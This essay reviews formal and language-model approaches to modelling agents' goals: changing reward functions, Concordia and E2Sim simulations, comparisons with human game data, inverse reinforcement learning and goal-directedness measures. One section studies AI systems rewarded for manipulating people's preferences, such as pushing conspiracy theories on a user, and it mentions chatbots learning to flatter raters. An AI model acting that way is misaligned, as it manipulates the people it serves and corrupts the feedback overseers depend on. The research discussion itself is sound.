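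In one simulation where cooperative goals gave four times as much reward, the follower sometimes responded to the leader's single-landmark goal by choosing a cooperative goal that included the same landmark, instead of copying the leader's goal. The leader would go to that landmark anyway, so the follower only had to reach the other landmark. Similarly, if Ann hears that Ben is going to make pastry, she might decide to make a berry pie, which is a different goal that depends on his.

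These agents had an easier problem than Ann and Ben because they chose from a fixed list and reaching a landmark didn't use it up. If both foragers adopt the goal of filling their own baskets, their goals match in form but conflict.

### Changing what another agent wants

So far, no agent has changed another's goals. Suppose that at γ = 0.6 both foragers are selfish and greedy, so each gets 2. Ann then persuades Ben to care about her, with a weight of 1.5 on her return, while she remains selfish. If she is greedy, Ben now values restraint at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and greed at 2 + 3 = 5. He therefore switches to restraint, which gives Ann 3 and him 1. Restraint is the better choice under his new goal, but it halves his own return, which was all he valued before.

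*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose goals can change. It adds a set of possible "cognitive states", written θ, to a one-agent decision process, and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function determines the person's next θ as well as the next state of the world, so an AI system's actions can change how the person will judge what it does.

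In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins with a strong dislike of them, so the first showing scores −100. It turns him into a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Over ten showings, the total depends on whose judgement counts:

| Which goal judges each showing | Total for ten showings |
|---|---|
| The goal Bob has at that moment | +800 |
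| The goal he had at the start | −1,000 |
| The goal he has at the end | +1,000 |

Adding θ to the state gives the modeller a single function to maximise, but doesn't settle which of these totals it should produce.

Judging a system by the goal a person has at each moment rewards it for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple models in which a system can permanently change someone's goal. If the new goal allows a higher average reward than the old one, changing the goal is always the best policy over a long enough period, because the gain continues and eventually outweighs the temporary loss from making the change.

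Judging by the original goal has risks too. If Bob were a believer from the start, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. The original goal can also require changing the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to rate each step at −10.

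Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | What judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The goal held at each step | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The goal held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The goal held at the start | People can get stuck with old goals or suffer for them |
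| Natural shifts | The goals the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on improving those goals and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The goal held at each step, provided goals develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The present goal, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still exert influence |
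| Privileged reward | One goal that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every goal the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Looking one step ahead fails with clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. ParetoUD allows a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every goal the person could come to hold, and then excludes any policy that another permitted one improves on. Ann's persuasion of Ben fails this test because, by his old goal, the result is worse than the 2 he had before. If the foragers instead persuaded each other to adopt a weight of 0.5, and then moved from joint greed to lasting restraint, each would get 2.5 instead of 2, an improvement by both their old and new goals.

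Carroll and colleagues see similar objectives in existing AI systems. A video recommender that learns from clicks resembles the real-time case. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the final-reward case, and may learn to flatter its raters.

The formal model can't determine which influence is legitimate. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would then favor the later goal. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are simple and that they assume the person's possible goals, and how those goals change, are known. Their model also can't directly represent a preference about how one's goals should change. For example, Ben might welcome coming to care about Ann through friendship but object to her making him care through deceit.

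Several of the eight objectives are also hard to apply to two agents who influence each other, because they compare what happens with what the person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. If Ann and Ben have shaped each other's goals for years, it is hard to say what Ben would have wanted without her.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences partly through interacting with an AI system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences changed over time in different ways. Some participants, for example, came to consider fewer factors in their decisions. The paper concludes that different kinds of change call for different responses from an AI system. Someone who now ignores a factor may have decided that it doesn't matter, or may just have stopped paying attention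 to it, and there is much reason to prefer the later judgement only in the first case.

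## Simulated people who do not maximise a goal function

In most of the models so far, even when Ben influences what Ann wants, she still looks for the action that scores highest. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely do this. They lack the time and knowledge to compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

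Suppose each bush Ann passes is equally likely to hold any number of berries from one to ten, and she picks the first one with at least seven. On average she looks at 2.5 bushes and gets 8.5 berries. A maximiser would do the same if looking at a bush took as much effort as 0.8 berries are worth, because stopping at seven then gives the best average result once the effort is deducted. If the effort rises to the worth of 1.2 berries, a maximiser will at once accept six, but a satisficer will lower her standard only after some disappointing searches.

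Many agents in social simulations follow rules instead of searching for the best action, like a forager that picks the nearest bush clean. If the modeller changes how fast berries grow back, a maximiser may change its behaviour, but this forager will still go to the nearest bush and strip it.

### Asking what such a person would do

A modeller who writes rules has to foresee every situation that needs one. Large language models, programs trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, offer a way to avoid this. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for simulations in which a language model decides what each agent does.

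A Concordia agent's long-term memory is a collection of sentences about what it has seen and done. The full record would soon be too long to give the language model at every step, so the program retrieves only the relevant memories. It uses them to update several components, each a short statement about one aspect of the agent, such as its plan or mood. A component can also contain ordinary code. For example, a hunger component might count the calories the agent has eaten.

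The program then combines the components into a prompt, the text that the language model continues. Concordia's design follows the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as if they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

Suppose the program retrieves Ann's memories that the patch held four berries this morning and that Ben took only one yesterday. The model might answer that this is a shared patch which will last only if both foragers hold back, that Ann is a considerate neighbour, and that such a person picks one berry. The last answer becomes her action. In symbols,

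a_t ~ p( · | f(z_t) )

where z_t is the set of components at step t, f arranges them into a prompt, and p gives the probability of each possible continuation. The sign ~ means that the program draws the action at random using those probabilities. The formula contains no G_Ann and no expected return. If Ann has a goal, it is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Ann wants enough berries for a pie".

A separate program runs the world. It is called the Game Master, after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, and it also uses a language model. It reads what each agent is trying to do, decides what happens and tells the agents what they can observe. It keeps track of quantities the modeller cares about, such as the number of berries left, and can reject an action that would require more berries than there are.

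Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the agents in Concordia are not reinforcement learners. A designer who wants a particular behaviour from a reinforcement learner has to reward that behaviour. In Concordia, the designer describes the agent's social position instead. The agent may adopt goals such as making money, but these are qualitative and depend on the situation. It adapts by revising its descriptions of itself and its circumstances, without adjusting the language model to earn more reward.

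Vezhnevets and colleagues also deny that the agents maximise utility. A maximiser that plans ahead imagines several courses of action and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, while a Concordia agent predicts how a text will continue. March and Olsen drew a similar distinction between a "logic of consequence" and a "logic of appropriateness".

An agent may still act like a maximiser if its prompt tells it to behave like an economist, and a modeller can add a component that runs a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers also commonly train language models further with rewards based on people's ratings, so rewards may have shaped Ann's answers even if she receives none in the patch. This doesn't settle whether the model has stable goals of its own. Someone who watched Ann could also fit a goal function to her choices afterwards and describe her as if she were maximising it.

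An advantage of this design is that agents' values can change during a run. People often want something because others want it, as in fashions and financial bubbles. Carroll and colleagues' model of changing goals requires the modeller to list in advance every goal a person might come to have. In Concordia, Ann can hear Ben praise nuts, remember it and start looking for nuts herself, although nobody gave nuts a score.

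### Rationality as a norm

Several of the same researchers turned this design into a theory of human behaviour. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats people as if each had a language model in their brain and acted by completing familiar patterns. The researchers want readers to judge the theory by its usefulness, and don't present it as a description of how people really are.

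In this theory, appropriateness is the standard for how people should behave, speak and dress in a given setting. Among strangers, it depends on norms. The theory defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative if there is a widely shared convention of encouraging it or discouraging its opposite. For example, if foragers conventionally frown at anyone who takes the last berry, leaving it is a norm. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, but they follow implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to say exactly what the rule is.

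The theory is meant to explain why norms depend on context, are often arbitrary, mostly work without deliberation, can change quickly and rely on sanctions. It also implies that people needn't share goals to live together, as long as they have ways of settling their conflicts. Leibo and colleagues apply the theory to AI using a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Writing a reward function that captures every such exception is hard, but a language model can already identify objects that probably belong to somebody.

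A version from March 2026, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, treats maximising as a practice that some communities teach and enforce. It describes two sequences of questions that people can learn to ask themselves. One is March and Olsen's. In the other, people ask what their options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. They use this second sequence where others expect it of them. For example, a journal may reject an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility, and a manager may get into trouble for making a decision without a cost-benefit analysis.

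In the paper's main example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. If she thinks about her next meal and recalls a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing. Her liking for apples is one sentence among several, and its effect on what she does depends on the others.

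Leibo and colleagues also cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with the bows they make. The bows work well, but the makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in their design and often justified their choices as the Hadza way. This is good evidence that skilled people can get excellent results without working out the consequences of each choice. It doesn't rule out an as-if model of the bows, because generations of imitation and selection could have improved the design without any maker understanding why.

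The paper's case against utility theories rests largely on simplicity. Those theories need both a process that maximises and a utility function that the modeller supplies. The theory of appropriateness needs only pattern completion, which can imitate maximising when the context calls for it. Leibo and colleagues conclude that if both kinds of theory explain the same facts, the one with fewer assumptions is better.

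Judging the theory by its number of mechanisms makes it look simpler than it is. G_Ann fits on one line, but the network that completes Ann's patterns was trained on a large part of a culture's writing, which the modeller also supplies from outside. Because the network can complete almost any pattern, the theory also rules out very little unless the modeller specifies beforehand which norm will apply.

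The argument from changing tastes is stronger. Someone may prefer rock music at one time and electronic music later, so any method that infers a single fixed goal from their behaviour will fail. A modeller can add the person's friends and past listening to the state, but must then specify how these affect their taste. A language model can generate a plausible prediction without being given these rules, though the prediction may be wrong.

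### What a prompt leaves unstated

The best defence of goal functions is that readers can inspect their assumptions. Anyone who reads G_Ann, the transition function T and the discount factor γ can see what Ann supposedly wants and calculate that lasting restraint is an equilibrium only if γ is at least 2/3. If foragers with a γ of 0.6 preserve their patch, at least one of the stated assumptions must be wrong.

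A language-model Ann who leaves berries for tomorrow is harder to learn from. She may be responding to a prompt that calls her patient, or to the many texts in the model's training data that praise sharing. The model may also have recognised a famous story about overused commons and avoided its unhappy ending. The modeller can't calculate a threshold for γ and has to run the simulation many times with different prompts. Vezhnevets and colleagues themselves warn that language models were trained on many papers about the prisoner's dilemma, may reproduce stereotypes of social groups, and are sensitive to how a question is worded.

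Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, accept that explicit rules can be rigid, but argue that removing them only moves the assumptions into prompts, schedules and software, where they are harder to check. An agent can play its role convincingly and still decide in a way no real person would. For example, it might explain at length why money matters to it and then ignore a change in prices.

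Their other main point is that a society consists of more than people talking to each other. Laws, prices and recommendation algorithms determine what people see and can do. In a simulation that contains only conversations, a modeller can represent a new recommendation algorithm only as an extra instruction in the prompt. Even the starting conditions can decide the result. Putting a news item in every agent's prompt, for example, assumes that everyone hears the news at once, even if the modeller wanted to study how it spreads.

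Li and Tao propose writing such simulations as an extended Markov game. Besides the usual parts of a Markov game, the modeller specifies who can act at each step, who sees what, and what everyone knows at the start. Each agent has a reward function R_i, which records how institutions reward or penalise its actions, and a policy P_i, in which a language model chooses an action from the agent's observations and mental state. The definition doesn't require P_i to maximise R_i, so a modeller can keep the visible payoffs of a Markov game without assuming that people maximise them. An equilibrium then serves as a benchmark for what maximisers would do. The paper reports no experiments, and its formulation doesn't guarantee a realistic simulation.

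Leibo and colleagues object that the payoffs in such games are guesses that reduce a complicated situation to a few numbers, and that small changes in the order of the payoffs can greatly change the result. The berry patch is similarly sensitive to γ, but a reader who doubts the value of γ can change it and recalculate.

### Long-term goals in E2Sim

Goals written in words raise further problems when a simulation lasts for weeks. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates two months in the lives of ten connected people, including a doctoral student, her colleagues and the staff of a children's hospital.

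Each simulated person has a fixed background, personality, set of habits and long-term aspiration, such as becoming a professor. Other parts of the person's state change, including plans, interests, relationships and knowledge. "Stage goals", such as submitting a paper, fall between the aspiration and the day's activities and take many steps. A person can have several at once, add new ones and return to old ones. A stage goal counts as complete only when there is evidence that each of its conditions has been met, and that evidence may have to come from someone else.

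The program divides each day into six slots. In each slot, one part proposes a goal for work and another proposes a goal for the rest of life. The two exchange reasons, and a selector chooses one goal or both. The language model then writes several ways the activity might go, from good to bad, and the program picks one at random. A judge decides whether it can happen fully, partly or not at all. The program then updates the world, delivers messages and schedules later consequences. Other people react only to what they have learned, so a colleague can't respond to a failed experiment before hearing about it.

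Each of these steps addresses a particular problem, and the first three problems appeared in early runs:

| Problem | Solution |
|---|---|
| People who acted directly on long-term goals finished months of research in days | A smaller goal for each slot |
| When the prompt for a work task also mentioned life needs, people attended to those needs in every slot and neglected the work | Separate proposals for work and life, followed by a selector |
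| People kept choosing courses of action that went well, even when told to consider setbacks | A random choice among possible outcomes |
| People with a limited view of the situation may propose things that couldn't happen | A judge |

Telling the language model to be realistic wasn't enough, and these additions restore some of the structure that a goal function and a transition function would have provided. The selector sets how much work matters compared with the rest of life, as weights do in a weighted sum. The random choice and the judge determine what follows from an action, as the transition function T would.

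Gong and colleagues did not compare the simulated lives with human data. They ran E2Sim once for 60 days, which produced 3,600 records of what people did, and ran four simpler methods once each from the same starting point. The simpler methods asked a language model to write the people's actions directly. The same language model generated all the lives and served as evaluator:

| Measure | E2Sim | Four simpler methods |
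|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate actions | 22.3% | 60.5–73.5% |
| Meaningful chains of events per 1,000 records | 21.4 | 3.9–10.3 |
| How coherently events developed (0–100) | 88.9 | 71.3–90.1 |
| How well people's changes fitted their history (0–100) | 52.1 | 47.8–56.5 |
| How plausibly people worked together (0–100) | 93.3 | 92.8–95.9 |

E2Sim's simulated people repeated themselves less and led more eventful lives, but they weren't clearly more consistent. Gong and colleagues state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not resemblance to real people. Real people repeat themselves a lot, so without human data nobody can say whether a repetition rate of 22 per cent is more lifelike than a rate of 60 per cent.

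The researchers also continued the simulation for another 14 days with one part removed at a time. Without the random choice of outcomes, the share of actions that failed to happen as stated fell from 49 to 19 per cent, and exact repetition rose from 2 to 8 per cent. This supports the researchers' view that the language model is biased towards good outcomes. But the program gives each outcome on the model's list the same chance, so how often things go wrong depends on which outcomes the model lists rather than on how often such plans fail in real life.

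When simulated people couldn't form new stage goals, their old ones kept them busy for a while. But in the second week they had no active project in 30 per cent of slots, compared with 1 per cent in the full system. New chains of events shrank from an average of 8.7 actions to 2.0, but the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5. A person who does few new things gives the evaluator fewer changes to question, so a high consistency score may be a poor sign of a realistic life.

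A seven-day comparison with Concordia showed similar problems with long projects. In one Concordia run, people obtained the approvals for a new product and launched it in a single step, whereas in E2Sim the product had to wait for the bank's reply. The estimated running cost was $6.83 for E2Sim and $102.69 for Concordia.

### One person as a debate

E2Sim treats work and the rest of life as separate influences on what a person chooses to do next. In *A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling*, Hu, Tong and Xu (2025) model the whole person this way, as an "inner parliament" whose members each represent a psychological factor. They use it to simulate difficult students for trainee teachers.

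One simulated student has parts for fear of failure, anxiety about maths, spatial reasoning, pursuit of goals, fluency with routine procedures and belief in her own ability. When the teacher asks a question, each part proposes a response. The parts then argue for two or three rounds, and can change position or form alliances as they do. The system bases the student's answer on the side with the most influence. Unlike the modules in a modular learning agent, the parts don't each learn from their own reward.

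If the teacher asks the student to solve 2x + 5 = 13, anxiety and fear of failure win the debate, and she says she is no good at algebra. If asked for the area of a triangle, she answers confidently, because her spatial reasoning is strong and geometry doesn't frighten her. The teacher's encouragement can strengthen her self-belief and change the result. The trainee can read the debate afterwards to see which parts won.

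A goal function could represent the student's fear as a penalty for attempting algebra, but it wouldn't give the trainee an argument to read. The example is weak evidence about real students because the designers made this student anxious about algebra and comfortable with geometry. Hu and colleagues suggest using the system to generate predictions and checking them against data from real students. A good test would be to predict how a particular student responds to a kind of encouragement the designers hadn't considered.

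### Comparisons with real people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents directly with people in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. With these agents, they repeated a large experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 by defecting against a neighbour who cooperated, and nothing from a neighbour who defected. The prompts gave the agents the goal of earning as much as possible.

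The researchers tried nine language models and used the one whose overall level of cooperation came closest to that of the human players. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early on and then levelled off. Individual players differed much less than people did, however. These are the average percentages of rounds in which a player cooperated, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Network | People | Language model |
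|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Numbers of neighbours vary | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Four neighbours, reshuffled each round | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Varying numbers, reshuffled each round | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but didn't correct this. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulated group can behave like a human group even when its members don't behave like people. The group-level match is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the model partly for that match. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports an even larger difference in variety, with the agents' responses varying 20 to 300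 times less than people's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 studies of how people think and act about online privacy and security. Twelve language models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones weren't reliably better. Some models scored above 95 on certain tests of behaviour when the prompt told agents to weigh costs against benefits and to apply bounded rationality, Simon's term for deciding with limited time, attention and knowledge.

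Those high scores don't show that the agents matched people closely. Each behaviour test checks whether a change in the situation makes an action more common, as it did in the human study. If the action is equally common in both situations, the score is 50. If 70 per cent of agents reveal something on a casual website and 50 per cent do on a formal one, the score is about 54. To score above 95, the action must be at least 63 times as common in one situation as in the other. The agents therefore reacted in the right direction, but probably far more strongly than people would.

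*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about maximising. It tested twelve models in five kinds of game. In one, a public goods game, four players each received 20 points a round and could put some into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each player, so a selfish maximiser would contribute nothing. People typically contribute about half at first and give less as the game goes on. Eight of eleven models came close to the human figure in the first round, but none matched how much people gave at the end.

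Bin Tareaf also presented the same information in different ways, which shouldn't matter but changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. In one model, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points. An agent that maximises a goal function wouldn't respond to the order unless the two actions were equally good. Substantive changes, such as a different personality or a moral description of the choices, had an effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

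Bin Tareaf also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting, and presented fixed offers from 10 to 50. A responder who wanted the most points would reject offers below 40 and accept those above it. The only model that did so was also the only one its developers had trained to reason step by step. Two others moved their threshold part of the way towards 40, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold.

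These results make it harder to accept that pattern completion alone explains why people respond to incentives. Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models trained to reason may do better. But failing to maximise didn't make the models behave more like people. A satisficer who wanted 35 points would accept an offer of 37 and reject one of 33, and someone who resented unfair offers would also have a threshold.

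## Whether behaviour can show what an agent's goal is

Some of the language models in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game accepted and rejected offers without any clear threshold, so they weren't maximising their points. Someone defending the fixed single-goal model could still say that they were maximising something else. Unless the modeller restricts what the goal function may be, no behaviour counts as evidence against that model.

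### A goal function for any behaviour

Suppose Ann comes to the patch every morning, picks one berry, throws it at a tree and goes home. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a recipe for a reward function that makes this the best thing she could do. Write π*(s) for whatever Ann does in state s, and let

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise.

Ann now earns 1 at every step, so with γ at 0.9 her return is 10. Any other behaviour earns less. The recipe works for every deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Enlarging the state extends it to behaviour that depends on Ann's memories and to goal functions that score only states.

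If Ann decides everything by tossing coins, a constant function will do. When every state scores 0, all policies have a return of 0, so each of them is optimal. (Abel and colleagues' examples of tasks that no reward can express don't contradict any of this. In those examples the reward has to separate a whole set of acceptable policies from the rest, whereas here it only has to fit one.)

This is a problem for the as-if defence, which is only the claim that people behave as though they were maximising something. If any goal function is allowed, the claim is true of Ann, a thermostat and a stone, so it gives no information about any of them. The +1/−1 function also can't predict what Ann will do, because the modeller has to know what she does in every state before writing the function down.

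The defence works better for modellers who accept some limits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A goal function can help only if it is much simpler than a list of the agent's actions and the modeller chooses it before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to predict. "Ann wants berries in her basket" takes one line and applies to patches where nobody has watched her. It would be proved wrong if she had an empty basket and nothing else to do, but walked past a full bush.

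### Two goals that fit the same days

Even when a simple goal function fits an agent's behaviour, others may fit it equally well. Suppose that Ann and Ben have each taken one berry a day for a month from the four-berry patch, which never recovers once stripped. Ann may want berries for herself and be protecting her supply. Or she may like to leave food for the birds, with a goal function that gives 1 for each evening when at least two berries remain on the bushes. As long as Ben keeps taking only one berry a day, doing the same is Ann's best policy under either goal, so watching her for another month would not show which one she has.

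Now suppose someone replants the patch with a hardier variety that grows back to four berries every night, even after the foragers have stripped it. These are Ann's returns at γ = 0.9:

| Ann's goal | Patch | Always restrained | Always greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries for herself | Old | 10 | 3 |
| Food for the birds | Old | 10 | 0 |
| Berries for herself | New | 10 | 30 |
| Food for the birds | New | 10 | 0 |

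If Ann starts taking three berries a day, she wasn't feeding the birds. If she still takes one, she wasn't just protecting her supply. That wouldn't prove that she cares about birds, since she might be following a local custom of taking one a day. Testing for the custom would take another change.

The test also assumes that Ann knows about the new variety. If she thinks the patch will die when stripped, she will show restraint whichever goal she has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can make its behaviour impossible to predict even when the observer knows its goal. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and tries to cure as many patients as possible. It has learned that treatment A works 40 per cent of the time and treatment B 60 per cent. Its developers then consider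 using it for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

Two accounts of the disease fit all the system's data. Under the first, treatment A would help 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B 80 per cent. Under the second, A would help 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. An observer who doesn't know which account the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

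Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can at least rule out some action by an agent in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. Ruling out an action is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the original environment, and impossible if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how. Observations from several environments narrow the possibilities, so someone who wants to know Ann's goal should watch her in patches that grow back at different rates, not just for longer in the same patch.

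### Inferring goals from what agents do

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer usually assumes that they choose better actions more often without always choosing the best:

p(a | s) is proportional to e^(λQ(s, a))

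Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and λ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If Ann can only pick berries or rest, and picking berries returns 1 more, she picks berries 73 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and 95 per cent when λ is 3. A program then searches for rewards that make the recorded actions likely. It cannot determine the size of the rewards, because doubling them and halving λ gives the same predictions.

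A second agent makes the problem harder, because what Ann does depends on what she expects of Ben as well as on what she wants. Suppose an observer sees her strip the old patch on the first day. She may be impatient, with a γ below 2/3, so that greed is her best policy whatever Ben does. Or she may be patient, with a γ of 0.9, but think there is less than a one-in-eight chance that Ben will be restrained. In the second case, an observer who assumes that she trusts Ben will wrongly conclude that she is impatient.

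*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to infer each agent's rewards from recordings, without a model of the world or new experiments. The method assumes that agents care only about the states they reach, not about the actions themselves. Because the state describes all the agents, a reward can still depend on social facts, such as how close two animals are.

The program learns a set of features that describe each state, and gives each agent its own weights on them:

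r_i(s) = w_i · Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the list of features and w_i is the list of agent i's weights. For each action the agent could take, the program estimates how much of each feature would follow over time, discounting later amounts. It averages these estimates over what the other agents did in similar situations in the recordings, then applies the agent's weights to get the action's value. It adjusts the features, estimates and weights until the actions the agents took score higher than randomly drawn alternatives and the long-run estimates agree with the features of the states that followed.

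The averaging step assumes that each agent correctly predicts how the others tend to behave. If Ann wrongly expected Ben to be greedy, the method would model her as knowing he was restrained, and would have to attribute her suspicion to her goal. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs together with rewards to future work.

They first tested the method on three simulated games whose true rewards they knew. In one, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In another, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. In the third, each agent can collect its own gems for 1 point or join the other in collecting a gem worth 6. In all three games, when agents chose from a list of moves, the inferred rewards matched the true ones better than those from two earlier methods.

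The researchers also tested versions in which agents could move any distance in any direction, up to a limit. A correlation of 1 would mean that the inferred rewards rose and fell exactly in line with the true ones:

| Agent | Correlation with true rewards |
|---|---|
| Cooperating agents, average | 0.83 |
| Agent trying to reach a landmark | 0.72 |
| Adversary | 0.34 |
| The two gem collectors | 0.66 and 0.64 |

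The method recovered some goals well but the adversary's poorly. It was also worse at ranking individual steps by reward, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many steps had nearly equal rewards, so small errors could reverse their order.

They then applied the method to five pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The researchers allowed a mouse's inferred reward to depend on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. Leaders seemed to value particular places, while followers seemed to value being close to their partner. The difference at short distances was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

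Nobody knows a mouse's true rewards, so the researchers could not check this result as they had checked the simulations. A follower may like company, or it may stay close because that is how it gets the reward. The three parts of the inferred reward are added together, and none of them can represent whether both mice are in the right zone, so a high value for closeness might partly stand in for that. One could test this by rewarding each mouse for reaching a zone alone and seeing whether the followers still follow. Zhang and colleagues claim only to have found rewards compatible with the behaviour, since many sets of rewards could explain the same recordings.

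### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Inverse reinforcement learning will find some reward function even for an agent that wanders aimlessly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than guessing at random does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = E[ ln p(a | s) ] − ln(1/n)

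where p(a | s) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the action the agent takes. The prediction doesn't assume a perfect maximiser. It can assume any level of competence, with behaviour otherwise as random as possible, and the measure uses whichever level predicts best.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse scores 0 if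 it moves at random or if its movements make no difference to whether it gets the cheese.

Multiplying the goal function by ten doesn't change any of these scores. Unlike the +1/−1 recipe, MEG doesn't automatically count every agent as a perfect maximiser, provided the researcher specifies what the goal may be about and excludes the agent's own actions. If goals could be about actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because writing text is its action.

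The researchers tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, an agent with the best possible policy scored lower for the goal of reaching it. More policies now succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the target. But when they had the program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those. A researcher who didn't know the true goal might therefore have inferred one that was too narrow.

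MEG also has practical limits. Calculating it requires trying other policies in the agent's environment, which may be impossible with a wild animal and very slow in a complicated simulation. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different step at the start leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might help distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit the behaviour, as replanting the patch did in Ann's case.

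### The case against goals as inner properties

Goals may not be objectively measurable, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In their view, a measure like MEG describes how well a formal model fits an agent, not a property of the agent itself.

One of their arguments is that nobody can say exactly which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any cheese, or it may want to stop being hungry or to keep the cheese from another mouse. An experimenter can test any two of these against each other, but there will always be finer distinctions to draw. This is a good reason not to speak of *the* goal of a mouse, but it doesn't make all descriptions equally good. If Ann strips the new patch, for example, she isn't saving berries for the birds.

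They also imagine a grid with no cheese in it, where every route is equally good, so even aimless wandering is an optimal search for cheese. MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a mouse's movements in a grid without cheese provide no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

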